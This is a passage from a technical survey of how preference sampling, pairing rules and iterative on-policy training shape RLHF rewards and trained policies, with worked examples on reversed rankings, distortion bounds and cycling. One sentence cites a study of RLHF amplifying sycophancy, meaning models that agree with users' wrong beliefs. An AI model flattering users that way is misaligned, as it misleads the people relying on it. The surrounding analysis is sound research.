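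Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement among annotators stops the weights from growing without bound, because a large reward gap raises the loss whenever some annotators choose the lower-reward response. They show that an explicit limit on the weights can cause the same failure with a single annotator. Suppose the annotator's weights are 0.1 and 1, and the responses are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.001, 0.001), so the annotator ranks them a, c, b. If the fitted weight vector must have length 1, the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature, which separates a widely from the other two. The fitted order is then a, b, c.

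Ge and colleagues prove that a rule also violates unanimity for some populations if it must produce a linear reward and uses only the majority preference in each pair instead of individual votes.

These cases are constructed, but Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the failure occurs with real rankings. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Five people ranked four statements on each question. In each trial, the researchers fitted a linear reward with the logistic loss using 500 questions, representing each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features. The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

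Disagreement can reverse a majority preference even when each response has its own reward, so the figure for unanimous pairs is the clearer sign of a restricted reward. Another fitting method, which directly penalised reversed pairs, found linear rewards on the same features that reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%. Most of the errors therefore came from the choice of loss, not from a lack of suitable linear rewards. The errors were counted on the same rankings used for fitting, so the results do not show how either reward would rank new statements.

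### Richer rewards and more even comparisons

Making a reward more flexible does not remove the failure if its complexity is fixed in advance. Hollender and Kraiczy's constructions for polynomials and small neural networks, described earlier, need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible. The construction for polynomials of degree d in two features uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A developer can therefore fit any particular set of responses with a complex enough reward, but a polynomial reward of any fixed degree fails on some larger set.

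Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that changing the comparisons can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Under suitable assumptions, this works if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of feature space. The guarantee then covers every pair of responses, including pairs that annotators never saw.

Symmetry explains why this works. Let u be the difference between the features of two compared responses, and θ the list of fitted weights. At the minimum of the training loss, the average of [σ(θ·u) − P(u)]u is zero, where P(u) is the share of annotators who prefer the response that u points towards. If all directions of u are equally common, the average of σ(θ·u)u points along θ, and the average of P(u)u points along the mean of the annotators' own weight lists, each scaled to length 1. θ therefore points in the direction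 of that mean. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted weights also give that response a higher score.

The mean need not follow the majority. If 60% of annotators have one set of weights and 40% another, every pairwise majority agrees with the larger group, but the fitted weights lie between the two sets. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted reward can disagree with majorities even when the comparisons are perfectly balanced.

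A language model's samples are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Developers could get closer to that spread by selecting comparisons or reweighting them in the loss, but Hollender and Kraiczy only suggest this as a direction for research. It also wouldn't help in the length example, where annotators' values are not linear in length. Reweighting could change the sign of the slope, but one of the two extreme lengths would still rank at least as high as the medium one.

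### When an embedding merges different responses

Many reward models turn a response into an embedding and compute the reward from it, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the losses caused by this constraint from those that remain when every response has its own embedding.

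They start from the excess loss, which is the amount by which a reward's loss exceeds that of a model that knows every preference probability. Let Q(y, z) be the average preference probability over all pairs that have the same embeddings as y and z, weighted by how often the sampler draws them. The excess loss is then exactly the sum of two terms:

- the embedding loss, E[KL(P(y ≻ z) ‖ Q(y, z))];
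- the agreement cost, E[KL(Q(y, z) ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z)))].

The embedding loss and the agreement cost are both averages over pairs drawn from the sampler. The embedding loss measures how much information about preferences is lost when the embedding merges responses, and the agreement cost measures how badly the reward fits the information that remains.

Q and the averages both depend on the sampler, so the sampler can change a ranking through merging alone. Suppose that, as in the length example, everyone has the same preferences. They prefer y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃, but the embedding merges y₁ with y₃. The merged pair gets a higher reward than y₂ if the sampler draws y₁ more often than y₃, and a lower one if it draws y₃ more often.

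Dong and colleagues illustrate the two terms with a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. The sampler draws all three equally often. An embedding that merges y₁ and y₃ forces their rewards to be equal. Separating all three responses removes this restriction, but still no rewards fit the cycle, because the log-odds around it add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and they would have to add up to zero.

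In this example, every Q is ½ with the coarse embedding, so equal rewards fit perfectly. The embedding loss is 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero. With the finer embedding, the embedding loss falls to zero, but equal rewards are still the best fit and the agreement cost rises to 0.038. The finer embedding makes the cycle visible without changing the total loss.

Dong and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the chance that three sampled responses form a cycle. In the example, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the actual cost. They also show that refining the embedding never increases the average squared difference between P and Q.

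They tested these predictions on synthetic data and three real datasets, Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They embedded the items with pretrained language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. On every dataset, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, for both ordinary reward learning and DPO. They conclude that the best number depends on the dataset.

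The opposite movement of the two terms fits the theory, but the total is harder to interpret. If each distinct embedding can have any reward, every reward available with a coarse embedding is still available with a finer one, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot rise. A rise in the measured total must come from how the rewards were obtained, for example from gradient descent that stopped short of the minimum. In the DPO tests, Dong and colleagues averaged a fixed policy's implied rewards over merged responses, so they did not refit the policy for the finer embeddings.

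The name "agreement cost" can also mislead. In the length example, each response has a different length, so using length as the embedding gives an embedding loss of zero. All of the excess loss then counts as agreement cost, even though the annotators all agree and the loss arises because the model makes reward a linear function of length.

### Disagreement, a restricted reward and too little data

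A ranking that changes with the sampler can thus have different causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | Do more comparisons from the same sampler remove it? | Do separate rewards remove it? | Can it occur when everyone has the same values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | No | No | No |
| Restricted reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Too little data | Yes | No | Yes |

Disagreement here includes conflict between the criteria that annotators apply.

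Too little data can look like either of the other causes. In the length example, the second sampler gives a slope of 0.13 with unlimited data. Random error would make the fitted slope negative about 24% of the time with 100 comparisons and about 1% of the time with 1,000. Two datasets from the same sampler could therefore lead to opposite rankings, so developers can conclude little from a difference between two samplers until they know how much the ranking varies between repeated samples from each.

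To tell the causes apart, developers could take a few responses to one prompt and collect many judgements on every pair. They could then fit a separate reward for each response, repeating the fit with the pairs weighted as different samplers would weight them. If the order of the responses changes by more than random error can explain, the cause is disagreement. If that order stays the same but the full reward model's order changes under the same weightings, the cause is the restricted reward.

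Giving each response its own reward removes the errors caused by a restricted reward function, but it requires far more data because each reward then depends only on comparisons that involve its response or link it to others. It also provides no score for a response that nobody has compared, and training a policy constantly requires scores for new responses.

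## From the reward to the policy: reference model, pairing rule and lost welfare

When a change in the sampler reverses the order of two rewards, the effect on the trained policy depends on the tilt strength η, because training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(η[r(A) − r(B)]). In the running example, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B's reward is higher than A's by 0.305 when the sampler draws all three equally often, but A's is higher by 0.208 when C makes up a tenth of the sample. The table shows the trained policies if the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability.

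| η | Odds of A over B, C at 1/3 | Odds of A over B, C at 1/10 | Probability of A, C at 1/3 | Probability of A, C at 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 18% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.2% | 98% |

At η = 5, changing how often the sampler draws C moves the probability of A from 18% to 74%, although both trained policies almost never produce C.

The reference policy also affects which response the trained policy favours. If it wrote A 20 times as often as B, A would remain more probable than B under uniform sampling until η passed about 9.8. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this influence for models that agree with users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Training at first makes agreement more common if agreeing has a positive covariance with the learned reward under the reference policy, which means that the responses that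 agree have a higher average reward than the rest.

The same rule explains why A's probability in the table rises from a third to 38% at η = 1 under uniform sampling, even though B has a higher reward. A's reward of 1.24 is above the average of 0.77 for B and C, so weak training moves probability from C to both A and B. Stronger training then moves it from A to B.

Some magnification would occur even with a perfect reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the trained model might favour apples by 90 to 10. With a uniform reference policy, the Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.85 reproduces the 70–30 split at η = 1 and gives 90–10 at η = 2.6. The sampler does not affect this example, because a Bradley–Terry reward can always fit a single pair exactly. But when the sampler determines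 which response has the higher reward, it also determines which one benefits from the magnification.

### Measuring the loss in average utility

To measure how much this can cost people, Gölz and colleagues use distortion, a concept that Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced for voting rules in 2006. Annotators choose noisily according to their utilities, as described earlier. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can differ in any way between annotators, but everyone has the same choice sharpness β. For a given population, the loss is the ratio

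(highest average utility of any policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

with unlimited comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 3 means it can deliver as little as a third of the achievable average.

If training must keep the policy within a KL divergence of τ from the reference policy, the numerator includes only policies within the same limit. Developers normally penalize KL divergence instead of setting a fixed limit, but the two are equivalent here because a policy that is best under the penalty is also best among all policies that are no further from the reference policy.

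Without a limit on drift, the reward-based method puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at least (1 − o(1))β and at most of order β², where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as β grows. These bounds cover DPO as well, since it fits the same rewards. They also prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

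(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. This assumes that each annotator makes one comparison and that the number of responses is large. If annotators make several comparisons each, the result still covers every method that gives a response at most probability 1/m when it loses to each of the other m − 1 by majority vote.

This limit comes from the population described earlier, in which every pair is tied although one response has a much higher average utility than the rest. A method given only ties can do no better than guess. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that choosing each new pair based on earlier answers does not help. Nash learning from human feedback, covered with the other remedies, attains the limit exactly.

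The values below come from the formulas in Gölz and colleagues' proofs. The second column shows how often an annotator picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0.

| β | Choices of the better response | Best possible distortion | Reward-based method, at least | Reward-based method, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

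Gölz and colleagues consider the middle row a plausible setting and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. If annotators never made mistakes, β would be infinite and Borda's rule would have no finite bound, as was already known in voting theory. Inconsistent choices help because they carry some information about how strong the annotators' preferences are.

### The linearisation lemma

All the upper bounds rest on one inequality between win rates and average utilities. Let U(y) be the average utility of y, L = ¼ the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = [σ(β) − ½]/β its average slope up to the largest possible gap. Then

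β[ℓU(x) − LU(y)] ≤ P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ β[LU(x) − ℓU(y)].

For the right-hand inequality, take an annotator who values x at u and y at v. If u is at least v, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(β[u − v]) − ½ is at most βL(u − v). If u is less than v, the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at −β and 0, so the same quantity is at most βℓ(u − v). Because ℓ is no larger than L and utilities are not negative, both bounds are at most β(Lu − ℓv). Averaging over annotators gives the right-hand inequality, and swapping x and y gives the left-hand one.

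To bound the reward-based method, let ŷ be the response with the highest Borda score, y* the one with the highest average utility, and Ū the average utility of a random draw from the sampler. Averaging the lemma over the sampler gives

S(ŷ) − ½ ≤ β[LU(ŷ) − ℓŪ] and S(y*) − ½ ≥ β[ℓU(y*) − LŪ].

Since S(ŷ) is at least S(y*), ℓU(y*) ≤ LU(ŷ) + (L − ℓ)Ū. The last term comes from the sampler. It would vanish if the curve were straight, because L and ℓ would then be equal. To limit it, Gölz and colleagues use the fact that the highest Borda score is at least ½, so Ū is at most (L/ℓ)U(ŷ). Substituting this gives U(y*)/U(ŷ) ≤ (L/ℓ)². The best possible distortion is L/ℓ, and the extra factor of L/ℓ in this bound comes from the sampler's term.

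The population used to prove the lower bound for the reward-based method shows that the sampler can cause a real loss of welfare. The following version has β = 4.6 and three groups, with sizes chosen so that a and b tie.

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.0099 |

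Response c's win rate against b is about 0.01 percentage points higher than a's, while a beats c with 50.7% of choices. If the sampler nearly always draws b, c has the highest Borda score, and training yields less than a third of a's average utility. But a has the highest score once a and c together make up more than about 1.5% of the sample, so almost any other sampler would have avoided the loss for this population.

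### A sampler far from the reference policy

A limit on drift can make the loss much larger. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c. A small minority values b at 1 and the other two at 0. The majority values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. The minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), which shrinks roughly as e^(−β). (The proof sketch in the paper's main text leaves out the minus sign, but the full proof in the appendix has the correct size.)

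The sampler draws c nearly all the time, so the rewards of a and b depend on how often each is chosen over c. Majority members mildly prefer a to b, but they almost never choose either over c. At β = 10, they choose a over c 0.012% of the time and b over c 0.005% of the time. Minority members choose b over c almost every time, but a over c only half the time. This gap is much larger than the majority's, so b gets a higher reward than a, even though majority members would choose a over b 73% of the time.

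The table gives the size of the error, and the share of the sample that c must make up for b to overtake a when a and b are equally common.

| β | Minority's share | Average utility of a | Average utility of b | Ratio | Share of c needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.187 | 0.063 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 0.100 | 0.00045 | 220 | 99.94% |
| 15 | 0.0003% | 0.067 | 0.000003 | 21,800 | 99.9996% |

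If there were no limit on drift from the reference policy, this mistake would be harmless, because c has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. Welfare is lost when the reference policy splits almost all its probability equally between a and b and gives c almost none. Training then cannot raise c's probability enough to matter, which leaves only a and b, the pair that the reward misranks. Probability shifts to b when it should shift to a, and the loss grows exponentially in β.

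The error can also arise with a uniform sampler. In the appendix's example, the set contains at least 4e^β copies of c, which is about 88,000 when β is 10.

The reference policy has to be just as extreme. At β = 10, the reward of c exceeds that of b by about 7.6 when the sampler almost always draws c. Training at η = 10 therefore multiplies the odds of c over b by about 10³³. For the trained policy to almost never produce c, the reference policy must give c a probability of around 10⁻³⁷ or less, even though the sampler draws little else. The trained policy then gives b 97% of the time, and its average utility is about 1/28 of what an equally large shift towards a would have achieved.

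### When the sampler matches the reference policy

In the standard pipeline, the sampler and the reference policy should be the same when training starts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, use it to generate the comparison data, and then start training from that same model. The sampler and the reference policy differ when developers use a dataset of other models' responses, or filter the samples before showing them to annotators.

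Gölz and colleagues left open how large the distortion can be in the matched case. The lower bound of about β still applies, but they explained that an upper bound is difficult to prove because it depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the distortion is of order β when the sampler equals the reference policy and training uses reward clipping, which cuts off rewards outside a fixed range. This is the best possible result up to a constant factor.

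When the sampler and the reference policy differ, the distortion in what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime grows as β times B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two give to the same response. If neither makes any response more than a hundred times as likely as the other does, B is 4.6. If the sampler nearly always draws a response to which the reference policy gives a probability of 10⁻³⁷, B is about 85. The exponential loss therefore requires an exponentially large B. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* accordingly describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

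Matching the sampler to the reference policy limits the welfare loss but does not make the ranking independent of the sampler. In the example with A, B and C, if both are uniform, they match exactly, but the trained policy still favours B because C makes up a third of the sample.

This result does not address a mismatch that develops during training. The policy moves away from the model that generated the comparisons, while the reward stays fitted to the original samples. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* shows that even unlimited comparisons and training may then fail to produce the best policy. The next section covers what happens when developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

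### Ratios, averages and single prompts

Because distortion is a ratio, it can be huge even when the difference in average utility is small. In the three-response construction at β = 10, the ratio between a and b is 220, but the difference in average utility is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 15, the ratio is 21,800 and the difference is even smaller. The population in which every pair is tied approaches its worst ratio only as all average utilities approach zero. Ratios also depend on where zero lies, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 0.1 to everyone's utilities would leave every choice unchanged but reduce the ratio of 220 to about 2.

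An average can also hide a large transfer between groups. Take the earlier utilities for the running example, where the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. With annotators who follow their rankings, a uniform reference policy and η = 5, the two samplers give these results:

| Share of C in the sample | Majority's average utility | Minority's average utility | Overall average |
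|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The best possible overall average is 0.60, so the loss ratios are only 1.04 and 1.12, even though the majority's average falls by more than half. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the aggregate loss, which Gölz and colleagues measure, from its own subject, which is how the loss arises between individual participants or groups.

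The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and lets the policy give each response any probability within the limit. It therefore leaves out the errors from shared parameters described in the previous section, which could make the loss larger. The loss could also be smaller, because actual populations may be far from the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per respondent, and measured average utility on held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in its worst-served group, and their method, which gives different groups different policies, had 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible answers, and the comparison does not include the reward-based method.

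### Pairs that are not drawn independently

All the bounds above assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently from the same sampler. Developers often use other methods, such as comparing every new response with a fixed baseline, or drawing several responses and showing annotators only the ones that the current reward model scores highest and lowest.

Let ν(y, z) be the probability that developers compare y with z. The condition for the fitted rewards becomes

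Σ ν(y, z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0 for every y.

The fit still matches each response's observed win rate, but every response now has its own mix of opponents, so the Borda result fails.

This is easy to see with a fixed baseline, where every comparison includes the same response. There are then only two pairs to fit and two reward differences to adjust, so the fit is exact. Each other response's reward relative to the baseline is its log-odds of beating the baseline. Suppose 1% of choices between B and C go to C, so that the rewards stay finite. The table sets the reward of C at 0 and assumes that the two pairs are equally common.

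| Baseline | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 99% | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| B | 60% | 69.5% | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.41 | 0 |

When every comparison is against C, B's reward is 4.19 higher than A's, and training at η = 5 would multiply the odds of B over A by more than a billion. No annotator chooses between A and B, so the 60% majority for A has no effect. With B as the baseline, B wins more of its comparisons than A does, but A gets the higher reward because it beats B directly. With A as the baseline, B and C get the same reward even though 99% of choices between them would go to B.

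Comparing the best and worst of several samples has a less extreme effect. Suppose developers draw four responses from the uniform sampler and compare the two that the current reward ranks highest and lowest. If that reward ranks B first and C last, 64% of the comparisons are between B and C, 18% are between A and B, and 18% are between A and C. The refitted reward puts B ahead of A by 0.68, compared with 0.31 for independent pairs, and at η = 5 the odds of B over A rise from 4.6 to about 30. If the current reward ranks A first instead, most comparisons are between A and C, but B still ends up 0.53 ahead of A.

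*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proposes a related exploration scheme that samples from a mixture of three policies: one that favours responses whose value is uncertain, a version of that policy tilted towards high estimated reward, and another version tilted towards low estimated reward. The Borda result holds, with the mixture as the sampler, if developers draw both responses independently from the mixture, but not if they always take one response from the high-reward version and the other from the low-reward version.

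Gölz and colleagues prove that with correlated pairs the reward-based method's distortion has no upper bound at all, even for a fixed β and with no limit on drift. They build a chain of responses for three equally large groups. At each step, the group that most values the current response gets nothing from the next one, while the other two groups gain a little less than half as much each. The first four responses at β = 5 are:

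| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

At each step along the chain, two groups gain and one loses, so each response narrowly beats the one before it while average utility falls. If developers almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the learned reward rises along it and is highest for the last response, which has the lowest average utility. A long enough chain brings that utility arbitrarily close to zero. If the two responses in each comparison were instead drawn independently, the loss at β = 5 could never exceed a factor of 6.4.

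However, the decline is slow. At β = 5, a tenfold loss requires a chain of roughly 200 responses, each compared almost only with its neighbours. A training dataset is unlikely to have this structure by accident. Gölz and colleagues are more concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous language models. The leaderboard deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may depend partly on how it chooses pairs.

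Developers have good statistical reasons to choose which pairs to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) derives a criterion that determines, up to constant factors, how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and picks the distribution over pairs that minimises it. The ideal distribution depends on the reward's true parameters, which nobody knows before collecting labels, so the paper substitutes those of the reference policy. If true parameters exist, a better choice of pairs lets developers reach the same answer with fewer labels. But when no single reward fits the population, changing the pairs also changes the answer that the fit approaches as labels accumulate, so pairs chosen only for precision can give a precise estimate of a different ranking.

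## Repeated training on samples from the current policy

With on-policy sampling, the policy generates the responses that people compare, their choices determine the learned reward, and training on that reward changes the policy. A response that becomes less probable is then compared with other responses less often in the next round. This can reverse the learned order of two other responses, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

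In many of these schemes, the reference policy also changes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes iterative DPO, in which the policy from one round usually becomes the reference policy for the next. It warns that a bias caused by noisy labels then carries over into the next objective and may grow. The calculations below include no noise, but the outcome still depends on how many rounds the developers run.

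### Three responses over several rounds

In the running example, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose developers train with IPO at η = 2, start from a policy that gives each response probability 1/3, and use the current policy as both sampler and reference in every round. IPO's reward is the Borda score, so each round multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.2 − c), where c is C's share of the samples.

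| Round | Share of C in the samples | Reward of A minus reward of B | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.067 | 0.366 | 0.419 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.215 | −0.007 | 0.404 | 0.468 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.446 | 0.481 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.492 | 0.467 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.437 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.098 | 0.760 | 0.238 | 0.002 |

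The reward is higher for B in the first two rounds and higher for A from the third, when C's share has fallen below a fifth. B is still more probable than A after round 3, because A has not yet regained the probability it lost relative to B in the earlier rounds. A overtakes B in round 4 and has about 96% of the probability after 20 rounds.

The model therefore favours the minority's first choice if developers stop after three rounds, and the majority's if they continue. With the utilities used earlier for this population, the majority's average utility rises from 0.40 at the start to 0.54 after three rounds and 0.81 after ten, while the minority's falls from 0.53 to 0.52 and then 0.24. Each minority member starts with twice as much influence as a majority member over the order of A and B, but loses this advantage as C disappears.

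The changing samples cause the reversal. If the developers kept the uniform sampler and only updated the reference policy, every round would favour B by the same amount, and B would have 79% of the probability after ten rounds. The starting policy also affects when the reversal happens. If it gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, B climbs to 85% after seven rounds, and A does not overtake B until round 17.

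DPO goes through the same reversal faster because its reward gaps are larger. With η = 2 and a uniform start, one round gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.34, 0.63 and 0.03. A second round gives 0.52, 0.48 and almost zero, which puts A ahead.

A is the Condorcet winner, so its Borda score is always above ½. When the policy is also the sampler, the average score under the policy is ½, so A's probability keeps growing and A eventually wins. By the same argument, the Condorcet winner eventually wins in any population that has one, provided that η is small enough for each round to change the policy only slightly, whereas no fixed sampler guarantees this.

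### How closely the reference and the sampler follow the policy

Chen and colleagues analyse a family of such loops with two settings between 0 and 1. The first, α, is how far the reference policy follows the current policy, and λ is the on-policy share of the samples. In round t,

π_ref,t ∝ π_t^α π_ref^(1−α) and μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)μ₀,

where π_ref is a fixed base policy and μ₀ is a fixed sampler, such as an earlier model. The next policy is the IPO solution for that reference and sampler:

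π_(t+1) ∝ π_ref,t exp(ηPμ_t).

The table above uses α = 1 and λ = 1. With α = 0, training always restarts from the same base policy, and with λ = 0, the samples never change.

When α is below 1 and the loop settles on some policy π, setting π_(t+1) = π_t = π and rearranging gives

π ∝ π_ref exp([η/(1 − α)] Pμ),

where μ is the sampler at that point. In the long run, partly updating the reference therefore has the same effect as keeping it fixed and raising the tilt strength to η/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, training is in effect ten times as strong as η suggests.

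Repeated training on samples from the current policy can change which response is most likely. With a uniform base policy, entirely on-policy samples and α = 0, the running example at η = 2 settles at about 0.39 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.21 for C. B keeps its small lead however many rounds follow, because C's share never falls below a fifth. At η = 3, the probabilities settle at 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, so A leads. A and B tie at η = 2.31. Keeping η at 2 but raising α above 0.13 also puts A ahead.

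Which option wins also depends on the on-policy share λ. Suppose α = 1 and μ₀ is uniform. C's share of the samples can then never fall below (1 − λ)/3. If λ is below 0.4, this minimum is more than a fifth, and B wins in the long run. If λ = 0.5, A wins, but it doesn't overtake B until round 13.

Developers have practical reasons for choosing an intermediate λ. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that on-policy methods are more expensive because they need frequent judgements from annotators or a reward model during training. It describes a cheaper approach, in which developers generate a batch of on-policy pairs beforehand and mix them with an existing dataset. The formula for μ_t assumes that both responses in a pair come from the mixed distribution, but this approach never pairs a new response with an old one, so the thresholds above may differ.

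### When the loop converges and when it cycles

Chen and colleagues prove that the IPO loop converges to a single policy from any start if

α + (ηλ/2)‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P − ½ is the preference matrix with ½ subtracted from every entry, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a list of numbers. Under this condition, each round brings any two policies closer together, as measured by the distance between their log-probabilities. In the running example the norm is 0.52, so with entirely on-policy samples and a fixed reference, training is certain to converge if η is below about 3.8.

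The condition is conservative. Chen and colleagues say the norm captures the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, but it is positive whenever any pair is not tied, even without a cycle. They also prove that the norm is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses, which gives a simpler test that does not require knowing the preferences. With 100 responses and α = 0, this test guarantees convergence if ηλ is below about 0.04.

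Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses, from best to worst, as 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of people then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. When response 1 is common in the samples, response 3 scores well because most people prefer it to response 1. As response 3 becomes common, response 2 gains for the same reason, and as response 2 becomes common, response 1 gains again.

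Chen and colleagues write the majority in such a cycle as ½ + a, and assume that the base policy and fixed sampler are uniform. A uniform policy then reproduces itself, since all three responses tie. If the policy starts slightly away from uniform, one round multiplies the deviation by α and adds a part at right angles to it, of size ηλa/√3. The deviation therefore grows, and the policy circles without settling, if

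α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

For DPO, the slope of the logistic curve at zero is ¼, so a small gap in win rate produces a reward gap four times as large. Near a tie, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with four times the tilt strength, which makes the second term 16 times as large as it is for IPO. The table applies these conditions to the three groups, for which a = 1/6, using only on-policy samples.

| α | IPO certain to converge if η is below | IPO oscillates if η is above | DPO oscillates if η is above |
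|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Never | 0 | 0 |

Fully updating the reference makes the loop unstable at any η, but the instability can grow slowly. With IPO at η = 2 and α = 1, the deviation takes about 38 rounds to double, and the lead passes from one group's favourite to another's roughly every 11 rounds. A developer who runs three or four rounds would see a steady drift towards one response and no sign of a cycle.

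Chen and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the DPO loop to converge. It is much stricter than the one for IPO because it depends on the square of the smallest probability that the fixed part of the sampler guarantees. For three responses, a uniform μ₀, λ = 0.5 and α = 0, the condition requires η to be below 0.014, though loops with a larger η may still converge.

### Concentration on the top response

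If preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that majorities don't shrink as responses get further apart in the order, neither reversals nor cycles can occur. Even then, repeated training can concentrate the policy on a single response.

In a single round of IPO, drawing better responses more often can widen the reward gaps. Suppose response i ranks above response j, and the sampler shifts probability towards the top of the order. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between i and j grows if i's advantage over j is concentrated on strong opponents. More exactly, i's average advantage over j against the top m responses must be at least its average against all responses for every m, and greater for some m.

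The earlier example with values of 6, 5 and 0 meets this condition. The best response's win rate is 23 percentage points higher than the second's against either of the top two, but less than half a point higher against the worst. As training makes the worst response rarer, IPO's gap between the top two widens. Chen and colleagues show that this happens more generally under the Bradley–Terry model when a few good responses compete with each other and a long tail loses to all of them. For example, if ten responses in a thousand are good and all the others are at least 6 below them in value, the result applies to any two good responses whose values differ by about 0.1 or more.

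Not all strongly transitive preferences meet the condition. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.6 each, while response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.9. The advantage of response 1 over response 2 is then largest against response 3, the weakest opponent. This advantage averages 0.17 under uniform sampling but close to 0.10 if the sampler nearly always draws response 1, so better samples narrow the gap in this example.

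The one-round result for DPO is weaker because it covers only small changes to the sampler and a weighted total of the gaps, and its proof drops terms that are negligible only when reward gaps are large. Under an exact Bradley–Terry model, DPO's gaps don't change.

Over many rounds, the policy concentrates mainly because the reference policy moves. Let G be the difference in Borda score between two neighbouring responses in the order. Each round adds ηG to their log-odds under the reference policy. If α = 1, these additions accumulate without limit, and Chen and colleagues prove that the policy puts all its probability on the top response in the long run. If α is below 1 and the base policy is uniform, the log-odds settle at ηG/(1 − α), so every response keeps some probability, though possibly very little.

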